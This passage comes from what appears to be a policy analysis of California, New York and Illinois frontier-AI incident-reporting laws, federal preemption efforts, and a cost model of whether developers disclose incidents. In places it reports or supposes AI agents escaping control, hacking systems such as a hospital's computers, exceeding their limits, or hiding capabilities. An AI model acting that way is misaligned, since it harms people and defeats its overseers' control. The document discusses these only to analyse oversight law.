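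Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. On that count, xAI had a duty to report incidents but faced no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

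### What would happen to whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a company has hidden an incident. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, update them monthly on the company's response, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to retaliation such as a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the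 disclosure.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. According to the committee's list, contractors lost their protection. LawAI considers this a serious gap because companies often use contractors to test for safety problems. LawAI also notes that the state's labor commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can sue for damages.

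Employees outside the safety teams depend on the reporting duty for whistleblower protection. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. LawAI explains that this covers an engineer who has reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to report a critical safety incident. If a federal statute lifted the duty to report, the company's silence would no longer violate SB 53, and the engineer would lose that ground for protection even if the statute left the whistleblower chapter unchanged.

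### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* (2026). The table sets out the three statutes as amended.

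| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Trigger for a report | Four critical safety incidents | The same four | The same four |
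| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
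| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| First yearly digest of incidents | January 1, 2027 | 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

For incident reports, the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI complained of has caused little extra work so far. All three states use nearly the same definition and ask for the same basic facts, so a developer could write one report within 72 hours and send it to four offices. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), treats New York's deadline as a marked departure from California's and the act as another unique state standard. That is a fair warning to a company's lawyers, who have to track every difference, but a developer that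 met the 72-hour deadline would also meet California's.

New York's and Illinois's deadlines also leave less room for delay. The time limit starts once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, so the developer can't put off the report by prolonging its investigation.

The laws differ more on audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, and that legislators removed the requirement before passage. Illinois kept its audit requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the act and checks whether the company has followed its own framework. The company must pay the auditor regardless of the result, and neither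 may hold a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Of the duties in the three laws, the audit most resembles a real compliance cost, and it is the only one that gives anyone outside the company a regular look at its records.

### Using a federal standard in place of California's

SB 53 already contains a limited exchange in its federal-equivalence clause, which Counsel Stack reproduces as subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code.

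The process starts when OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must have standards or requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reporting to California. OES can decline to designate a document that meets both conditions, and must withdraw the designation if the document stops meeting them.

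A developer that wants to rely on a designated document then declares this to OES. Until it withdraws the declaration or OES withdraws the designation, it complies with California's section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard violates California law, so California's attorney general could sue a large developer that missed a federal reporting deadline, even if no federal agency acted.

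A voluntary testing agreement with CAISI would not qualify, because an agreement between one company and an agency is not a law, a regulation or a guidance document. The agreement might well be meant to detect catastrophic risk, but it would also need reporting standards that match California's, and NIST has not announced any such standards in its agreements with developers.

The federal guidance of October 2026 on control incidents is a harder case, because the clause expressly allows guidance documents, which do not have to be binding. The guidance covers some events that SB 53 misses, since an AI agent can exceed its limits without injuring anyone. It leaves out other events, such as a person using a model to make a weapon, because a control incident involves actions that nobody instructed. The larger problem is that it asks companies to share the details voluntarily. A company that shared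 nothing would still meet that standard, so it is hard to call the standard equivalent to a duty to report within 15 days.

If the agencies rewrote the guidance to specify which incidents companies should report, to whom and how fast, OES could designate it. The guidance could remain voluntary under federal law, but California could enforce it against a developer that had chosen to rely on it. Companies that want to report to one expert federal office could pursue this without an act of Congress. As far as the public record shows, OES had designated no federal document by early December 2026. Because there is no federal reporting statute, it has had few documents to consider.

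California's clause is also narrow. It relieves a developer only of the duties in section 22757.13, so the published framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries, the ban on misleading statements and the whistleblower protections would remain. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal could have displaced all of them.

New York and Illinois adapted the clause in different ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state a copy of each incident report when it files the report federally. Under California's version, by contrast, state officials might learn of an incident only if a federal agency passed it on. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, including the audits, but only if that standard required equivalent audits, which no federal rule does.

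SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A defense contract that forbade a company to discuss a classified incident would probably create such a conflict. A testing agreement that doesn't mention incidents would not, because a company can honor it and still report incidents to OES. But a company and an agency could draft a confidentiality clause broad enough to create a conflict, so state officials have reason to ask to see the agreements.

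### Weaknesses in the state laws

Critics of the exchange sometimes overstate how clearly these laws let states see what happens inside AI companies. LawAI notes that a developer need not tell OES about a specific and substantial danger that has not yet caused harm, though the internal-use summaries may reveal some. The definition of catastrophic risk also seems to leave out a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models, a gap that Senator Wiener calls a mistake.

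There is a reasonable case for keeping these reports secret, since the Legislature found that disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether OES acts on what it receives. There are so few frontier developers that a yearly digest detailed enough to be useful might also reveal which company it described, so OES may feel pressure to keep the digest vague.

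It is also unclear what OES can do with a report. LawAI finds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

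*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, takes a more favorable view of the law. It treats SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence while nobody yet knows which rules would work. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. This explains why the law is so light. But the report adds that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. If the law exists to produce evidence, a definition that excludes most incidents is a serious flaw.

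### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

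*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together with long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently over long periods), and that the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts.

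The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, given how well its predecessor had done on tests of long tasks. It said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

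OpenAI may have the better reading of its own document, and a company that writes a safety plan in good faith will sometimes word a sentence badly. But under this rule, OpenAI wrote the commitment, interpreted it, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, which it can change when it needs to, and not to violate the plan or lie about it.

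The allegation came from comparing two public documents and did not require access to OES's files. If SB 53 lapsed, OpenAI might well keep publishing both, as it did before the law existed. But the attorney general could no longer seek a penalty under the act if the company ignored them, and no court would be asked under it to decide who had read the framework correctly.

### Duties the states may add

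A federal ceiling would also block requirements that states were about to add. California is the furthest along. Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On November 18, 2026, he released expert recommendations that go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing from training through release, expand incident reporting, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

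These are proposals, and the industry may defeat or dilute them as it did parts of SB 53, although OpenAI asked in August 2026 for a stronger version of that law. In New York, a bill introduced in May 2026 would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act; the bill tracker Smith Moses (2026) lists it as still in committee. Even without that bill, New York's new office may from January consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, including what a developer must disclose after a critical safety incident.

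## Checking who has the power to lift state law

OpenAI sent its March 2025 proposal to a White House office, but the White House cannot grant the company's main request, preemption of state law. OpenAI acknowledges this in footnote 5 of its submission: "Federal preemption over existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress." The footnote is easy to miss because its marker is in the paragraph about a single "front door" to the government, not on the clause about preemption.

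### Why it takes an act of Congress

Only the Constitution, treaties and laws passed by Congress rank above state law, and an executive order is not one of these. It is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so it does not bind a state attorney general.

*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Charlie Bullock, LawAI, 2025) explains that a federal agency's rule can override a state law only if Congress has given the agency the authority to make such rules. The federal rule on car restraints defeated Alexis Geier's suit over the missing airbag because Congress had put the Transportation Department in charge of car safety standards. Congress has given CAISI no such authority over AI models.

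Judges can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, but each lawsuit deals with one law. California can waive its own reporting rules through the federal-equivalence clause. Only Congress can grant a general exemption from state law.

Days before President Trump signed an order on state AI laws in December 2025, *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (National Law Review, 2025) predicted that people challenging the order would quote OpenAI's footnote in court. They might, but a judge has no reason to defer to a company's opinion of the Constitution. The prediction also assumed that the order would try to cancel state laws, which it did not do.

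### Two failures in Congress

Supporters of preemption went to Congress first. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to that year's budget reconciliation bill. These bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority but have to deal with taxes and spending, so the drafters tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. Bullock notes that in the final drafts, a state risked its grants only if it chose to take a share of an extra $500 million. The drafters also tried to exempt laws on children's online safety.

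This was far broader than OpenAI's request. The moratorium covered AI laws generally, and developers would not have had to share anything in return.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. That margin doesn't show that senators reject preemption as such, since Blackburn herself released a draft bill in March 2026 that would override conflicting state laws and set federal rules.

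Later that July the White House published its AI Action Plan, for which OpenAI and the other developers had sent in their proposals. According to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, the plan told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, to "evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere" with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. OpenAI had wanted the Commerce Department to run an exchange with developers, but the instruction to the FCC neither grants relief from state law nor asks developers to report anything.

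In the autumn the White House tried to use the defense bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws, Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) reported in November that the administration was working with Republican lawmakers on a moratorium that could be added to the bill. That effort failed too, and Trump turned to powers he could use without Congress.

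### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2025) calls on Congress to create "a minimally burdensome national standard" and, until then, gives federal officials six tasks. In a June 22, 2026 review for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

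| Section | Who | Task | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Set up a task force to sue over state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Set up January 9 |
| 4 | Commerce secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished on June 22 |
| 5 | Commerce secretary | Make states on the list ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | No such notice by June 22 |
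| 6 | FCC chair | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list on June 22 |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission chair | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed statement on July 1 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Recommend legislation to Congress | No date | Framework on March 20 |

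None of these tasks lifts a state law. The order also says that it creates no enforceable legal rights, so a developer that California sued under SB 53 could not use the order as a defense.

The federal government may still target SB 53. A leaked draft criticized the law by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. Trump's final text names only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thought the change made federal action against SB 53 "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain".

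**Lawsuits.** The task force will probably base its main constitutional argument on the commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long inferred from it that states may not burden that trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Andreessen Horowitz made this argument against state AI laws in September 2025.

The precedents give little support to the argument that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate trade. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law, and Bullock reads the majority as holding that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors local businesses over outsiders. SB 53 hardly does that, since most of the companies it burdens have their headquarters in California. Supporters of the argument prefer a 1970 case in which the Court struck down an Arizona rule on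 packing cantaloupes. The Court asked whether the rule's burden on trade was "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, but it noted that the rule was not a safety law. To strike down SB 53 under that test, judges would also have to decide that reporting dangerous incidents does a state's residents little good, and Bullock doubts that they would overrule a legislature on that question.

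The order also directs Commerce to list laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This provision comes closer to covering state reporting duties. The First Amendment argument seems to fit SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework better than a requirement to send a confidential notice to an emergency office. A developer could also make that argument in court without the order.

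The first court fight was over Colorado's law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Jung writes that the court then blocked enforcement, and counts the case as the task force's first win. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says that no court had ruled on the suits before Colorado replaced the law in May. Both accounts could be right if the judge ordered a pause that the parties had accepted but did not decide whether the law was valid. Colorado is a weak guide to what would happen in California, because Governor Jared Polis had come to criticize the law he signed and the state's own legislators replaced it.

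Bullock thinks the order's funding conditions are the part most likely to affect state legislation. Congress set aside $42.45 billion for broadband in 2021, and states may have more than $21 billion left over for uses other than building networks. The order would deny that leftover money to states on the Commerce list. It also directs agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's binding promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money. A state that made this promise would be agreeing to give developers relief, without any act of Congress.

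States would have a reasonable case against the broadband condition, because Congress set the formula for the grants and did not mention AI laws. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt to make transportation grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. The broadband statute is harder to sue under, however, because it requires courts to uphold the agency's decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. Even a legally weak condition could hold up a state's money for years.

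If the aim is to relieve frontier developers, the pressure would fall mostly on the wrong states. Two conservative commentators whom Bullock quotes expected poorer, rural states to need the money, while California and New York, which have frontier AI laws, "can afford to take a pass". In September 2026 the broadband agency directed some of the remaining $21 billion to homes and businesses without service and said it would not issue more guidance on the rest right away, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

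**Deception.** The Federal Trade Commission's July proposal assumes that a state law can push a developer into misleading its customers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the Commission reasons that a company that fears liability for discrimination may adjust its model's answers. Users who don't know about the adjustment may then rely on answers that differ from what they expect. The Commission proposes that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the two conflict in this way. Bullock could find no earlier case in which the Commission had used its power over deception like this. Even if judges accepted the theory, it would not help a developer avoid incident reports, because telling Cal OES about an escaped agent doesn't change the model's answers to users.

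### A federal reporting standard from the FCC

Section 6 is the part of the order closest to the exchange that OpenAI proposed, since it contemplates a federal reporting rule in place of the states' rules. But it only requires the FCC chair to "initiate a proceeding to determine whether to adopt" a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. Trump did not specify which events companies would report, how soon, or whether reporting would be compulsory. A compulsory standard as strict as SB 53 might have satisfied California, while a voluntary one would have worked much like OpenAI's offer.

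The Commission's chair, Brendan Carr, said the day after the signing that the agency would open the proceeding (Yash Roy, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*, 2025). But the deadline depends on the Commerce list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in April that Commerce had not announced a list, and Jung described the FCC as "in limbo" two months later. Broadband Breakfast's November 29, 2026 review of a year of federal attempts at preemption did not mention an FCC standard.

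The Commission had already asked about state AI laws in a separate inquiry in September 2025, which covered state and local obstacles to building wired telephone and internet networks. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation on provisions concerning preemption* identifies section 253 of the Communications Act as the legal basis. Subsection (a) bars states from prohibiting anyone from offering telecommunications service, and subsection (d) lets the Commission override state rules that do. Some companies urged the Commission to read the section as broad authority over state AI laws, according to PYMNTS. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected.

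The companies read section 253 very broadly. A duty to tell California about a stolen model doesn't stop anyone from laying cable or selling phone service. A state could conceivably restrict AI in a way that did interfere with a phone network, for instance by banning software that routes calls, and the Commission might then have a case.

A wider FCC claim of power over AI developers would probably fail as well. The Communications Act covers telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of great importance. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, studied the FCC route and called it "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

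The Biden administration had a somewhat better legal basis when its Commerce Department tried to require reports from frontier developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, though that use of the act was controversial too. Bullock knows of no comparable power for the FCC. If the FCC adopted a standard anyway, a developer that relied on it and stopped reporting to California would risk state penalties if a court later struck the standard down.

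### Pressure on state legislators

The White House can also try to persuade states not to pass laws. Early in 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, was sponsoring HB 286, a frontier AI bill much like SB 53. It had the same computing threshold and 15-day reporting deadline, a similar revenue threshold for the heaviest duties, and similar provisions on safety plans and whistleblowers. It went further on children, requiring a protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

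On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and viewed it as "unfixable". That left Fiefia no way to satisfy the White House by amending the bill. The bill had no opposition in a House committee but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It's hard to tell how much the letter contributed to the bill's failure, though Republican senators had obvious reasons to take it seriously. Fiefia says he withdrew the bill and will bring it back in the coming session. Defying the White House on this bill did not end his career. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

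Axios described similar interventions in other Republican states as an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach" in place of a federal policy. They have had less effect in Democratic states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, and Illinois followed in July 2026. With a letter like the one to Utah, the state gives up its incident reports and the federal government receives nothing from developers, unlike in the exchange OpenAI proposed.

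### Whether a federal framework should come first

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the legislative framework the order had called for. It is four pages long, and Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. It asks Congress to override state AI laws "that impose undue burdens".

The administration wants states to stop regulating frontier AI development and asks Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body" for AI. It argues that building frontier models is inherently an interstate activity that affects foreign policy and national security. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* finds this plausible but argues that an interstate matter of national security is exactly what the federal government should oversee. Egan and colleagues make much the same objection.

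Settling the federal rules before removing state laws also has a tactical advantage. While state laws stand, developers have a reason to accept a federal law that imposes duties on them, because it would spare them from dealing with many states. If Congress removed the state laws first, opponents of a federal duty would only have to block the next bill, which is much easier than passing one.

The administration responds that companies bear the cost of many rulebooks now, while Congress may take years to act. Trump's order says that fifty regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue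 from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Like OpenAI's bill totals, the $600 billion estimate covers state AI laws as a whole. Wagener counted 1,134 bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The estimate doesn't show what SB 53's reports and published frameworks cost the few companies that must produce them, which a legislator considering relief from that law would need to know.

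The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is better founded in other areas, such as online safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 2026 panel where Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave an example. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it, so a company subject to both has a real problem. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress could match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption deal with direct contradictions.

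Fiefia, also on the panel, wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. So even a prominent opponent of broad preemption accepts that the federal government should lead on catastrophic risk, the main subject of SB 53. He plans to reintroduce his own bill in the meantime because Congress has not acted.

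Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, so that it would override only state laws less strict than the bill itself. With 56 seats in the new Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to end debate under the current rules. They are also well short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto, so any such law will probably need Trump's signature.

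## Working out whether a developer would report a costly incident

If Congress exempted developers from state law, CAISI would learn about incidents only from companies that chose to report them, since it cannot demand their logs. Critics of the exchange expect companies to hold back the reports that matter most. A developer loses little by reporting a new way outsiders get around a model's safeguards. But if one of its own agents escaped and broke into a hospital's computers, reporting it could lead to lawsuits and delay a product launch.

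This is an argument about costs, and a simple formula helps to show when it holds.

### Comparing the cost of reporting with the risk of silence

Let c be everything that reporting an incident costs the company. If the company stays silent, the incident comes out anyway with probability q, perhaps because a victim traces the attack or an employee talks. The company then bears the public damage from the incident (C), an extra loss for having hidden it (L), and any legal penalty for not reporting (F). A company that simply compares expected costs will report if

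c < q(C + L + F)

Suppose, using invented figures in millions of dollars, that C is 50 and L is 20, and that the chance of exposure, q, is 0.2. If the law sets no penalty, the right-hand side is 0.2 × (50 + 20), or 14, so the company would make a confidential report that costs it 5 but not one that costs it 30.

A penalty of 1, the most California can seek for a violation of SB 53, raises the limit from 14 to 14.2, which changes almost no decisions. A penalty of 100 raises it to 34, so the company makes the report that costs 30.

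Now suppose that relief from state law is worth 100 to the company. Under both of OpenAI's 2025 proposals, a company would earn relief by joining a federal program or entering an agreement. It would keep the 100 whether or not it reported an incident, so the limit stays at 14. Relief affects the decision only if the company loses it when officials discover that it hid an incident. The 100 then acts like a penalty, and the limit is 34 again.

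| Arrangement | Loss if the silence comes out | Company reports if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70 | 14 |
| Penalty of 1 | 71 | 14.2 |
| Penalty of 100 | 170 | 34 |
| Relief worth 100, earned by signing up | 70 | 14 |
| Relief worth 100, lost on discovery of silence | 170 | 34 |

The defense that relief gives the government leverage therefore holds for the arrangement in the last row, which OpenAI did not propose. The amount of leverage depends on what the relief is worth. Critics describe SB 53 as a light law, and if they are right, losing an exemption from it would matter little to a company. Relief worth 2 would raise the limit only to 14.4. An exemption from Illinois's audits, or from the shutdown powers that Newsom's experts recommended, might be worth far more.

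An incident that a company reports in confidence can still become public, through a leak or through the same victim who would have exposed it anyway. If the chance of that is r, then c includes r × C. With C at 50, a report can cost as little as 5 only if r is no more than 0.1, which is half the chance of exposure if the company stays silent. Reporting could lower the chance that much if federal experts helped to contain the incident before anyone else noticed it. If reporting makes no difference to the chance of exposure, C adds the same amount to the expected cost of both choices and cancels out. The company then reports only if its other costs, such as lawyers and extra scrutiny, come to less than q(L + F). That limit is 4 with no penalty, 4.2 with a penalty of 1 and 24 with a penalty of 100.

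Whether companies will hide their worst incidents also depends on whether r is above or below q. A larger C makes reporting more attractive when r is below q and less attractive when r is above q, so the critics are right in the second case. A voluntary channel therefore has to be confidential enough that an incident is less likely to become public if the company reports it than if it doesn't.

### How the law affects the chance of exposure

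*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies nearly the same formula to companies deciding whether to comply with India's data protection law. In its illustrative example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum penalty is 2.5 billion, and the damage to reputation is 1 billion. With a 15% chance that a breach occurs and regulators punish it, breaking the law costs 525 million on average, about five times as much as complying. Complying is cheaper whenever that chance is above roughly 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

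That is partly because the Indian fine is 25 times the cost of complying. California's fine is tiny by comparison, but detection still matters a great deal because q multiplies every loss in the brackets. In the invented example, doubling q to 0.4 raises the limit from 14 to 28. With q unchanged, the penalty would have to be 70 to have the same effect.

Relief from state law could instead lower q. Without the duty to report, engineers outside the safety teams would lose one basis for whistleblower protection and have more reason to keep quiet. If q fell to 0.1, the limit would halve to 7. An exemption could therefore make a company less likely to report to either the federal office or the state.

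### What a report can cost

Lawsuits are probably the largest part of c. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms from AI, and expected companies to contribute to it. Eight years after starting the project, McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains why most have not. Someone suing a company has to establish a harm, and an honest written account of what went wrong is useful evidence that a court can make the company hand over. McGregor cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending.

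*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes the same habit in cyber insurance. Companies hide the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so other companies never learn from them.

A company's failure to investigate an event is a more serious problem than its silence about a known incident. The formula works only if the company knows what happened. If its lawyers discourage written investigations, the company may never establish that an event met the legal definition of an incident, and so have nothing to report. A penalty for not reporting will not affect that company unless an inspector can tell whether it was ignorant of the incident or concealed it. New York's and Illinois's deadlines partly address this problem, but a company can still avoid collecting the facts that would trigger them.

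A report could also delay a launch. CAISI cannot stop a release, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026. A developer's lawyers will notice that the department receiving the report can also restrict sales. Government contracts create a similar problem. Lehane's March 2025 page offered participants an easier path to government work, so a company that accepted might have to report its failures to a customer.

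The risk of leaks also affects the decision. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, warns that worry about exposing intellectual property leads to under-reporting. r rises as more officials read a report, and former officials say the administration has asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI argue that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Consistent with this, Anthropic drew criticism for its disclosure about Claude Opus 4 while its rivals stayed silent.

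### Evidence from hidden cyberattacks

Nobody can count the AI incidents that companies have successfully hidden. The closest evidence on how companies decide whether to report comes from cyberattacks. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) compares attacks that public companies disclosed between 2010 and 2015 with attacks that companies hid and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders discovered a hidden one.

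The researchers read the gap mainly as a sign that companies had hidden the more severe attacks, rather than simply as a penalty for hiding them. The companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of records stolen support this reading. In the formula's terms, hidden attacks had a larger C, but it is unclear from the data how much of the fall was L. Still, critics predict the same pattern for AI, with companies disclosing minor events and keeping quiet about serious ones.

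From the same market data, the researchers estimate that managers disclosed an attack when investors already saw about a 40% chance that one had happened. In the formula, a public disclosure costs the company at least C, so without a penalty, disclosing is worthwhile only if q is above C/(C + L). That threshold is 50/70, or 71%, in the invented example, and L would have to be 1.5 times C for it to fall to 40%. The comparison is rough, because what investors already suspect is different from the chance that a secret comes out later. But both thresholds suggest that companies volunteer bad news publicly when they already expect others to find it.

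The Securities and Exchange Commission's guidelines required the companies in this study to disclose attacks that materially damaged their business. Companies that stayed silent most often said the damage was immaterial, but the researchers suspect the real reason was usually fear of the lawsuits that almost automatically follow a disclosure. The vague threshold gave companies a respectable reason not to report, and SB 53's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk" could do the same for AI developers.

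The researchers used membership in the high-tech industry as a sign of high litigation risk, and found that high-tech companies were more likely to disclose. Their explanation is that this risk makes withholding information more expensive. In the formula's terms, liability raises L along with c.

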